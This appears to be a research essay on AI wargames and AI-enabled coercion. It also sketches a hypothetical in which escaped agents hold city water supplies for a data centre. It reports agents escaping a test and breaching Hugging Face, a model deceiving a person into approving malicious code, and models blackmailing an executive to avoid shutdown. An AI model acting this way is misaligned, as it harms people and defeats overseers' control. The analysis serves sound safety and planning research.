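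In these exercises the adversaries are criminals who use AI as a tool. Shamir and colleagues list six issues that dominated discussion, and none concerns ransom, although criminals who break into computer systems often demand one. The pressure they describe comes from the government, which can press FlowGPT's developer to act in turn 1 because it funds the company. The government loses that advantage in turn 2, because developers find it harder to monitor or restrict a model that people run on their own machines.

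Two other sets of RAND games provide little evidence of demands by an AI. *Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games about the adverse effects of AI in Europe, played between October 2025 and February 2026, and its summary mentions no demands. In the Societal Warfare games, which Arnold, Doll and colleagues (2026) describe, the adversary is China rather than an AI.

### Possible reasons for the lean towards disruption

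RAND has not said why the agents in Robot Insurgency ask for nothing, so every explanation is an inference.

Convenience might explain why no promise is kept or broken in Robot Insurgency, but not why nobody makes one. A demand usually requires somebody to work out what happens after the players accept or refuse it, which is awkward in a two-hour game. Robot Insurgency, however, ends once the players have made their second recommendation and looked back at their first, so the facilitator could record their answer to a demand in turn 2 without adjudicating it.

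The mystery in turn 1 probably had more influence, since players would have much less to argue about if the attacker told them what it wanted. This explains the agents' silence in the first turn but not in the second, when the players already know what attacked them.

The best-supported explanation is that there is no agreed account of what an escaped AI would want. People tend to define loss of control by how much damage it causes and whether anyone can stop it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts events into three grades. A "deviation" causes some harm, but less than the threshold US agencies use to identify national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes a test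 for defence organisations that leaves out intent. Under this test, control has failed when the people responsible cannot prevent, interrupt or contain an AI's unauthorised actions in the time the mission allows.

Both works appeared after RAND had run the game, so they did not influence it, but they show how common the approach is. It makes sense for engineers, who have to stop a system whatever it is trying to do. A game designer who begins with such a definition knows how much damage to write into the scenario, but not what the AI would demand in a ransom note. Some scholars would object to giving the AI demands at all. In Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem*, a scholar of technology law argues that AI agents pursue a fixed objective by every means that nobody has ruled out, rather than going rogue.

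Agencies' existing duties may also have played a part. Governments already employ people who isolate networks, restore power and manage emergencies, and a game about damage gives them familiar work. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole problem as one of emergency response. When players in Robot Insurgency needed a list of infrastructure to protect, they used the sectors that the US Department of Homeland Security had already defined. But governments also employ diplomats, sanctions officials and hostage negotiators, and RAND invited people from the State and Treasury departments. Officials like these would also have had work to do if the agents had made a demand.

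### Turn 2 with a demand

Suppose turn 2 begins as before, with the agents in control of factories and water systems. The agents then send the White House a message offering to restore the water supply in ten US cities if the government gives them the use of a large data centre for a year. The government has 72 hours to answer.

The players must first find out who sent the message, because criminals or a foreign government could claim to speak for the AI agents. The real agents could settle the question by restoring one city's water at an hour they had announced and then cutting it off again. This would show that they control the supply and can also stop the harm, which more destruction would not show. Even then, one group of agents might be unable to speak for the rest, since the scenario describes many of them and mentions no leader.

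Making the threat credible is easier, because the agents have already killed people and players will readily believe they would leave the water off. But the threat also depends on engineering details that the designer has to supply. The demand works only if the equipment is intact, the controls are locked and repairs would take much longer than 72 hours. If the attack has destroyed the pumps, the agents cannot restore the water and have nothing to offer in exchange. If engineers can open the valves by hand within two days, the agents lose their leverage before the deadline.

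Assurance is the hardest part to write convincingly. The agents have no record of keeping promises, and the payment would give them more computing power, which they could use to run more copies of themselves and attack again. Suppose three weeks without water would cost $20 billion and the data centre is worth $5 billion. Players see a 90 per cent chance that the outage will last if they refuse, and a 30 per cent chance that the agents will take the payment and leave the water off. Paying would cut the expected loss from $18 billion to $6 billion, so the agents' leverage is $12 billion. That is more than the data centre is worth, so paying looks sensible. If an adviser persuades the players that the extra computing power raises the chance of betrayal to 70 per cent, the leverage falls to $4 billion and they should refuse.

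The two sides could reduce the need for trust by trading in instalments, a tenth of the computing power for each city's water. The government would then risk only a tenth of it at each step. It could also keep control of the data centre's electricity and cut it off if the water stopped again. Neither arrangement is safe. Once the tenth city has its water, the agents have all the computing power and could start again elsewhere. Cutting the electricity protects the government only if the agents cannot copy themselves out of the data centre.

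A single message would change most of the decisions in turn 2:

| Decision | Original turn 2 | Turn 2 with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Who carried out the attack? | Does the sender control the water, and can it speak for all the agents? |
| Negotiation | Does not arise | Answer, stall or refuse, and who speaks for the government? |
| Shutdowns | Which systems should go offline to stop the spread? | Would a shutdown also destroy the agents' ability to restore the water? |
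| Counterattack | What would damage the agents? | Attack now, or hold the attack back as a threat? |
| Backup water supplies | How quickly can they restore service? | Can they make refusal affordable before the deadline? |
| China | How can both countries lock down networks? | Will both refuse to supply computing power, or will one make its own deal? |
| AI companies | Can they help to analyse the agents? | Can the government make one of them hand over a data centre? |
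| The public | How can officials prevent panic? | What should they tell ten cities if they refuse to pay? |

Several of the original requests would become more valuable. Backup water supplies would help people and also weaken the agents' bargaining position, and the channel to Beijing would help prevent a separate deal. A counterattack would become riskier, because a partly successful one might end the offer without ending the outage.

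RAND could run this version in its usual two hours and learn whether players would pay and what they would want to know first. To see how players react when the agents keep or break the promise, RAND would need to add a third turn with two versions, one for each outcome.

### Whether an AI would bargain at all

An escaped AI might never try to negotiate with a government. It would struggle to make its promises believable, and opening negotiations would reveal what it needs and perhaps where it is. It would also have little reason to ask for computing power if it could steal it.

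Events in 2026 give this objection some support. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that they also took control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. They did so without bargaining. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had used fake accounts to gain access to a service for attempted cyberattacks. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* recounts that the model then tried to hide its tracks. The institute also reported that an agent had tried to put malicious code into a public software project, which required a person's approval. The agent sought that approval through deception rather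 than threats. According to Eurasia Review, it invented identities to win the person over, but the person refused.

An AI might gain power without breaking into any system. Benjamin Boudreaux, who helped to design Robot Insurgency, has since worked with the RAND mathematician Alvin Moon on how people could gradually lose power to AI. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, he describes "agenda control", in which an AI decides which options people see while they still make the final choice. They would receive no threat, and might feel only that their decisions were getting easier.

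If AI agents' preference for staying hidden rules out a ransom note, it also counts against RAND's Robot Insurgency, in which the agents kill 26 people and seize factories. A planner who accepts turn 2 of that game has already assumed that the agents are not hiding, so the planner cannot reject a ransom demand on the grounds that they would hide.

Unlike coercion, disruption is something an AI can cause without meaning to. OpenAI described its models in the July incident as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test they had been set. An agent like that could damage a water system as a side effect of some other task. To coerce a government, it would have to plan, communicate and hold back harm it could do. A coercion scenario therefore needs more assumptions than a disruption scenario that begins with the same hacking ability, and planners have reason to consider it less likely. That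 doesn't justify leaving it out of the games altogether, especially as AI models have attempted blackmail in laboratory tests.

Stealing also has limits. Stolen computing power is useful only while somebody supplies the building with electricity, and a government that discovers the agents will start to cut it off. Once hiding has failed, the agents could threaten to shut off the water if anyone disconnects a particular data centre. This would be deterrence, which is easier than compellence because the government would only have to leave things as they are. The government would still fear what the agents might do with more time, but a designer who doubts that an AI would ask for a new data centre could have it warn the players not to switch off one it already occupies.

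## Games in which a state uses AI to put pressure on another

Unlike the agents in Robot Insurgency, a government that uses AI against a rival can state a demand, call off its hackers and point to bargains it has kept. Games about governments are therefore a better place to look for concessions than games about escaped AI. In July 2026, one such game put members of the US Congress in the target's position.

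### Ten targets and a three-token lead

On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran a tabletop exercise for members of the two House committees responsible for homeland security and for strategic competition with China. A bipartisan group played the United States, and an AI agent named Red Kraken played China. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the researchers trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Reporters had to leave before play began, so CSIS's account is the main public record of the moves.

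Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes a game whose scenario begins in the summer of 2027, when China holds a huge military exercise around Taiwan that in effect quarantines the island. Beijing avoids the word "blockade", and US officials cannot tell whether China is trying to coerce, blockade or invade Taiwan. Intelligence analysts suspect that Chinese hackers have begun to target the ports, railways and airports that American forces would use to deploy. Some attacks cause disruption at once, while others seem meant to preserve access for later. The players had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that run them, and whether moving US forces would deter China or make the crisis worse.

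Each side distributed a limited supply of tokens, representing its resources, across ten "attack surfaces". Five were traditional targets: ports, maritime awareness (knowing what is at sea), freight rail, airports and roads. The other five, which CSIS called the "emerging AI layer", were credential targeting, misinformation, sensor manipulation, logistics optimisation and prompt injection (tricking an AI system into following an attacker's instructions). A side won a surface if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

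| Move | What the US team did | Where Red Kraken attacked | What the attack did or aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread its defences over transport and AI systems | West Coast ports | Disrupted the ports for roughly three to five days, while rail and aviation kept running |
| 2 | Protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed | Ports again, logistics software, and IT services that connect shippers, carriers and terminals | Aimed at the contractors that the military relies on to move supplies |
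| 3 | Kept defending a wide range of targets | Undefended AI logistics software, including its training data and approval processes | Aimed to corrupt the information used to schedule cargo and allocate scarce capacity |

CSIS does not explain how a lead in tokens became a number of days. It does describe Red Kraken's moves as responses to the American ones, and under this rule an attacker that moves second has a large advantage. If each side has 20 tokens, Washington cannot protect every surface. If it puts two tokens on each, Beijing needs five to win any one of them, so it can win four. If Washington instead puts four tokens on each of the traditional targets, Beijing can win all five AI surfaces with three tokens apiece and have five left over.

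Being able to see the American allocation is a realistic advantage, because real hackers also look for weak points before they strike. But anyone who could see it would find the gaps, so finding them is little evidence of the agent's skill.

### What the "Mythos-level" premise added

In the exercise, China had obtained "Mythos-level" AI, a phrase used in both CSIS's event notice, *Opening Remarks* (2026), and the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). Claude Mythos is a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic unveiled in April 2026. Anthropic had given committee members a live demonstration in May, so some of the players may have already seen it find software vulnerabilities.

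Estimates of China's position vary. Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members' participation, said at the event that China was three to five months behind, but in the committee's release he said it was "no longer months behind us". CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments expect China to have similar models in slightly less than a year, if it does not have them already. The scenario is set about a year after the game, so its premise is reasonable on any of these estimates.

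The premise is harder to find in the rules. As CSIS describes them, neither the tokens nor the three-token lead depends on how good China's AI is. A designer could have represented better hacking by letting Beijing win with a one-token lead. If the United States had two tokens on every surface, Beijing's 20 tokens would then win six surfaces instead of four. CSIS could have run the game both ways to find out how much the premise mattered.

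Much of the AI in the game either served as a target on the American side or played the role of Beijing. Hackers can attack a scheduling model without having a powerful AI of their own. CSIS's precedent for the second move is Silk Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group that, according to Microsoft, used stolen credentials to reach the customers of IT suppliers.

The agent's training may also have conflicted with the premise. China presumably carried out most of those 150 operations without AI of this class. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that three characteristics have confined most cyber activity to tactical uses, and that AI is likely to change all three, though not equally. An agent that imitates past operations may still act as if the old limits applied.

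### Delaying an army and changing a government's mind

CSIS concludes that the exercise "revealed a theory of cyber coercion", in which Beijing combines lasting access to networks, selective disruption and manipulated data to slow American mobilisation while keeping its intentions ambiguous. Most of this describes delay rather than coercion. Coercion would lead the president to keep ships at home that could still sail. If hackers close the ports, the ships cannot load whatever the president decides, so the attack is closer to what Schelling called brute force.

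In the scenario, Beijing wanted both to delay US deployment and to put political pressure on the administration. CSIS measured only the delay. Tokens determined who won on each surface, and CSIS judged Red Kraken's success mainly by the time it gained for China. The published rules had no way to convert a closed port into political pressure, or to record whether the players had become less willing to help Taiwan.

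Grierson's game showed the Admiralty in 1905 that delay is worth measuring, but the length of a delay means little unless it is compared with the time available. Suppose US forces need 21 days to reach Taiwan. A five-day delay brings them there on day 26, which is in time if the island can hold out for 30 days but too late if it can hold out for only 24.

In the second case, the president might decide not to send them at all. Some strategists would call that coercion by denial, which works by convincing an opponent that its plan will fail. On this view, Red Kraken had begun a coercive campaign, but its success would still depend on the president's decision, and CSIS does not report one.

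CSIS's argument is stronger for the attacks that caused no immediate damage. Hackers who stay inside a port's systems without using their access are holding harm in reserve, as Schelling thought a coercer should. Beijing would not need to state its demand, because any American official would understand that China wanted the United States to stay out. But the players would also have to believe that staying out would end the attacks. Red Kraken attacked in all three moves, and nothing in the published rules would have stopped it if Washington had kept its forces at home.

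The ambiguity that CSIS counts as an advantage for Beijing helps with delay here, because officials lose time working out what is happening. But it also weakens coercion, because they can only guess what would satisfy Beijing.

Attacks on American ports might instead help China coerce Taiwan. The quarantine threatens the island directly, and Taiwan's government has more reason to give in if American help looks late or doubtful. This would fit US intelligence agencies' judgement, reported by Defense One, that China is not planning to invade in 2027 and would prefer unification without military action. To test the idea, somebody would have to play Taiwan's government, and CSIS mentions no such player.

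"Revealed" is also too strong a word for what one game can show. The material Red Kraken drew on included CSIS's own Cyber Playbook studies, so some of the theory that came out of the game may already have been in the training data. CSIS says the exercise demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, but it reports no human Red team for comparison and no outside assessment of the agent's moves. By contrast, Wolfe asked four specialists on Russia to review the AI player in the George Mason game.

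CSIS did not test whether disruption at home changes politicians' minds, although its players were unusually well qualified to answer that question. Members of Congress know a good deal about political pressure, but CSIS had them allocate network defences, which is a job for specialists. A secret ballot after each move, asking whether they would still send forces to Taiwan, would have taken a few minutes and provided some evidence, though from a small group.

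Games about emergency response have less need to establish the attacker's aim. RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026) presents a game in which US banks, ports and power supplies come under attack as American forces deploy to defend Taiwan. Heather Williams, one of its researchers, says that China could be trying to keep the United States out of the conflict or simply to distract it, and that local responders carry the burden either way. An emergency manager can restore power without knowing China's aim, but a president deciding whether to fight needs to know it, because a concession might bring relief only if China is trying to keep the United States out.

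### Players who wanted to strike first

In RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, a rival's AI put pressure on the United States, and many players wanted to attack. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes six sessions that RAND ran in 2025. RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials played the president's main security advisers.

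RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario opens with the discovery that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that can analyse, write and repair software. As China starts using it, American spies lose access to Chinese networks because the flaws they relied on are disappearing. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit US manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Others cripple systems in Taiwan just before a major typhoon. The evidence points towards Beijing but is inconclusive, since the AI may have escaped its operators' control or a third party may be exploiting the confusion. The first possibility is probably why RAND also classes the game as a loss-of-control scenario.

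Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures. They proposed sabotaging LING MAO or exploiting the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it".

If China repaired a tenth of the remaining flaws each day, fewer than half would be left after a week. Each day the United States spent on diplomacy or on finding the culprit would therefore reduce its ability to strike back. It would be under pressure to act quickly even though nobody had set a deadline, and no response from Washington would relieve that pressure. China could relieve it only by leaving flaws in its own networks, which it has no reason to offer.

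LING MAO's first effect is defensive, but it alarms the players because they fear a lasting shift in power. A game designer who gives a rival a frightening new capability with no demand attached may therefore see players escalate, where a coercer would have hoped for concessions. It is uncertain how far this would apply to a real cabinet, since the players in Cyber Surprise did not have to live with Chinese retaliation. The scenario as described also gave them nothing to accept or refuse, so the sessions cannot show whether they would have preferred a bargain.

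The players also knew little about what LING MAO could do or how far comparable American models had progressed. Similarly, in CSIS's 2023 experiment, players who knew less about a rival's AI chose a stronger military response in the last round. Neither result is firm, but together they give designers a reason to vary what players know about an AI separately from what it can do, because ignorance may account for some of the aggression they would otherwise attribute to the AI's power.

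### Pressure from a government's own citizens

In RAND's Societal Warfare scenario, a Chinese campaign to influence American public opinion exploits existing grievances about AI, including lost jobs and doubts about safety, and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Arnold and colleagues ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026 in which players advised the president during the campaign. The players included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers.

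Participants struggled to tell protest from foreign influence, and a cyber intrusion from the start of a physical attack, in time to decide on a response. They thought ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber measures might be too weak against such a fast campaign. State and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems under attack.

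Most usefully for a designer, players concluded that the campaign's messages succeeded because the audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. If they are right, giving China a more persuasive AI would change the outcome less than changing the public's mood beforehand would. But the scenario had already determined that the campaign would lead to unrest, so the players were explaining a scripted event, and the game did not measure what persuasion can do.

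In the scenario, a president could make concessions to calm the unrest, such as slowing the building of data centres or restricting the use of AI at work, and Beijing would benefit if American AI development slowed as a result. However, the demand for these concessions would come from American citizens. RAND's summary mentions no demand from China, and announcing one would undermine a covert campaign.

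Covert influence can therefore produce a concession without coercion, because the target changes course without receiving a threat from the state behind the campaign. If Beijing revealed itself and offered to stop, it would struggle to make the offer believable. It could withdraw its own accounts and agents, but people who had lost their jobs would still be angry. Arnold and colleagues recommend retraining workers and obtaining credible safety commitments from AI companies, which would address the grievances whether or not a foreign government is exploiting them.

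Physical attacks also take the scenario beyond non-kinetic means. If players recommended a major policy change only after an attack on a data centre, a designer could not attribute the result to AI or persuasion. To separate the effects, some groups would have to play the influence campaign without the physical attacks.

### AI as a faster attacker

The US Army's second AI tabletop exercise, described in the Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), had a much narrower premise. In a future Indo-Pacific crisis, an adversary uses AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting its attacks faster than people can respond. At the half-day event, held at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026, 14 senior executives from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike had to suggest existing AI tools that would help the defenders.

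In the exercise, each executive offered suggestions and then took questions from officers and officials, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. There was no detailed simulation. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that participants discussed how to lure and manipulate hostile AI agents, so deception came up as something the defenders might use.

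In this exercise, AI's advantage is speed. The adversary wants to get into the Army's networks and the participants have to keep it out, so it does not matter whether the adversary can make a credible promise. The premise is also easier to check than one about coercion, because engineers can measure how long an AI agent takes to find and exploit a flaw on a practice network, and how long defenders take to close it.

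Even a narrow premise can determine a game's conclusion. If attacks in the scenario outrun human defenders, participants can hardly recommend that a person approve every response. After the game, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, wanted a policy on how much autonomy to allow AI agents as the threat grows. The Army had also invited companies that sell automated defences to discuss whether it needed such products, which may have biased the discussion. Eubank says that none of the 19 points he wrote down was a product, which eases that concern, but the Army planned to test industry tools in two units.

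The Army has moved more cautiously than the scenario would suggest. Eubank said in October 2026 that a human still oversaw all the work of the Army's AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). At the time, the Army was about to choose two companies from more than 100 submissions to develop agents that could detect and respond to attacks on their own.

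### What the games counted as success

The table compares these four exercises with Robot Insurgency. "None reported" means that the published accounts mention no demand.

| Game | What the AI is assumed to do | Is there a demand? | Can players concede? | How organisers judged success or drew lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Escape control, kill people and seize machines and factories | No | No | Gaps in plans and abilities that players identified |
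| Red Kraken | Give China Mythos-level hacking; an AI agent also plays Beijing | None reported | They could hold forces back, but no published rule would then end the attacks | Three-token leads and time gained for China |
| Cyber Surprise | Repair China's software and possibly attack the US economy and Taiwan | None reported | No offer reported | Players' reasoning and the gaps they identified |
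| Societal Warfare | Supply grievances for a Chinese influence campaign and help to spread it | None reported from China | They could change AI policy, but no reported rule would then end the campaign | Recurring themes, missing abilities and recommended plans |
| Army AI exercise | Attack networks faster than people can respond | No | No | Useful suggestions for defending networks |

These games cannot show whether AI extracts concessions, because no player received an offer to accept or refuse. The Army did not set out to study coercion, and RAND's scenarios were meant to find gaps in preparation. Only CSIS drew a conclusion about coercion, and it did so from a game that scored delay.

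Only a small change to Red Kraken would be needed to test that conclusion. After the first move, Beijing could privately offer to take its tokens off the ports for as long as no American aircraft carrier sailed west of Guam. CSIS would subject two sets of groups to the same port disruption, make the offer to only one set, and compare how many groups in each kept the carriers back. If both sets held back equally often, the disruption alone would explain their caution. If the groups with the offer held back more often, the offer would have changed their decision.

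## What AI systems have been shown to do without physical force

Wargame designers can justify the abilities they give an AI with evidence from laboratory tests, experiments with the public and a growing number of real incidents. Most of this evidence is about hacking. Much less is about threats, and nearly all of that comes from simulations.

### Hacking

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network it had built. Zero Energy imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted an attack route in its earlier networks, but not in this one. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models had instructions to take administrative control of the research division's computers, but no advice on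 how to do it.

| Model | Successful runs, of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had spent five months on the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier simulated network only in April, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI.

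Several conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. It was also small, with no real users or cloud services. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models access to internal systems they should have had to break into, although they still had no passwords.

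How much each test condition matters depends on the game. The absence of OpenAI's safeguards matters little in a scenario about China, because a government with its own model would not have to bypass them. In almost any scenario, however, the lack of a security team is a major limitation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the result does not prove that AI can reliably breach hardened organisations or evade a capable security team. It also says, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute regards its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", because more money, better supporting software or a human partner could improve the models' performance.

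Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that the model will always succeed, since a model with a 78 per cent success rate would produce the same result about one time in twenty. More importantly, all twelve runs were on the same network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers a wider range of targets, including real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but none in the most difficult group. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14 and 17 per cent of the challenges in each of the first three groups. A wargame designer can therefore justify an AI that gets into many networks, but not one that can get into any network.

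Each Zero Energy run also ended once the model had control of its target, which was a set of office computers rather than the equipment that runs a power station. The model did not have to stay hidden for weeks, shut anything down or restore a service afterwards, so the runs did not measure all the abilities an AI would need to black out a region and then restore its power.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a live company with people defending it. OpenAI (2026) had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with safeguards reduced so that the test would show their full ability. On 8 July, agents running on these models began to reach the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's later technical report, they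 ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. Most of this activity came from agents running on the prototype. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the agents reached some internal data and passwords, but the company's investigators found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, largely with its own AI. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but learned that the system was OpenAI's only when OpenAI contacted it on 20 July. OpenAI first detected the suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after the escape. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs. Agents had been leaving messages for one another on an internal service since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool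 raised an alarm, and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue.

This incident makes the first turn of Robot Insurgency more plausible. A victim may know that an AI is responsible without knowing whose it is, and the developer may not know either. The incident gives less support to scenarios in which an AI keeps what it seizes, since the defenders removed the agents within days. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the incident is presented, although it hired outside firms to check the main findings.

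States and criminals have used AI for hacking too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and some of Claude's reported findings were false. More recently, attackers using AI have targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, according to The Jakarta Post. Engadget reports that some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after one such attack. However, "AI-powered" can describe anything from an attack run entirely by an AI to one in which an AI wrote a convincing email.

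### Extortion by people who use AI

Criminals have already used AI for extortion. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data, instead of locking the victims' files as in a typical ransomware attack. Some of the demands exceeded $500,000.

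Besides breaking in, Claude helped to choose which data to steal, studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and drafted ransom notes meant to alarm each victim. This is the closest example in the evidence to AI-enabled coercion, because it combines the ability to do harm with a demand that fits the target. A person still chose to make the threats and would have collected the money, so the case supports games in which a state uses AI as a tool, but not games in which the AI has its own aims. Anthropic reported the size of the demands but not how many victims paid.

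The same report described a seller with little technical skill who had used Claude to build ransomware and offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Here AI increases the number of people who can attempt extortion, which is different from making any one attempt more effective. A wargame designer could represent wider access with many small demands arriving at once, and greater effectiveness with a single demand that is harder to refuse.

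In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first ransomware powered by AI. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had written it as an experimental prototype, and nobody had used it against a victim.

### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with AI models. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 issues and measured participants' agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. When they combined the methods that worked best, a conversation moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at the start.

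A month after talking to GPT-4o, one of the models in the study, participants retained between 36 and 42 per cent of their original shift in opinion. At that rate, a 10-point shift would shrink to about four points, which could still matter in a close referendum. But a designer who lets an AI shift public opinion in the first turn should let some of that shift reverse by the third.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the individual did little to make AI models more persuasive, although scenario writers often imagine an AI that persuades people by knowing their private weaknesses. Additional training for persuasion helped much more, as did instructions to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

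Opinions about candidates may be harder to move than opinions about issues. *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports experiments with AI conversations during three national election campaigns. In the United States in 2024, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters toward her by about four points out of 100. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

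All these people had agreed to take part and gave the AI several minutes of attention. A foreign government has to win that attention first, usually against competing messages. Players in RAND's Societal Warfare games thought the audience's existing distrust mattered more than the quality of the argument. The participants also lost nothing by changing their answers, whereas a minister persuaded to give up a naval base would have to defend the decision to colleagues.

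Deception can work without changing anyone's opinion. In Hong Kong in 2024, criminals used AI-generated video to imitate senior staff of the engineering firm Arup on a call, and an employee transferred about $25 million. The employee had not been threatened and believed the instructions were genuine. In a wargame, an AI could likewise get an official to release money or a password by impersonating someone. Getting a treaty signed that way would be much harder, because many people would have time to check.

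### Threats by an AI system

*Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, provides the best-known evidence that an AI might threaten someone on its own initiative. In its main scenario, a model manages email for a fictional company. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and that he will shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Some other models did so far less often. OpenAI's o3 had a rate of 9 per cent, but in an adapted scenario, which Anthropic used because o3 often misunderstood the original.

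Anthropic deliberately put the affair and the shutdown in the same small set of emails and left the model few other ways to prevent its replacement. A language model might guess that the affair was included as material for blackmail. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. So the high rates do not simply come from a model playing along with an obvious test, although a model's stated belief is not reliable evidence of what caused its behaviour.

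*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) objects more broadly to research on AI scheming, comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and used too few controls. The objection also applies to using the blackmail figures in wargames, because a rate of 96 per cent in one scenario is not the probability that an AI will threaten anyone in another.

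Anthropic has reported little or no blackmail in this test from the Claude models it released from autumn 2025 onwards, a large improvement on earlier models. Part of the improvement may come from models recognising the test, because the scenario is now famous and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newer models, sometimes remarked that a situation looked like a test. A planner can conclude that developers know how to suppress this behaviour in a familiar setting, but has less reason to be confident about unfamiliar ones.

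The test also ended too early to show much about coercion. It counted a run as blackmail once the model sent the threat, and the executive never replied. We therefore don't know whether he would have cancelled the shutdown or believed that the model would keep his secret afterwards. The demand was also relatively easy to meet, since he only had to leave the system running. The results bear on whether an AI would make a demand, but a wargame designer would still have to decide how the target responds.

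### Bargaining in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with both sides able to respond to each other. Each model played each rival six times and itself once. Every turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose what it would really do. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time. A nuclear-level choice had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating further by accident.

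In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near the battlefield. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond a nuclear warning. In 16 games, a model threatened its rival's cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident pushed GPT-5.2 past the action it had selected.

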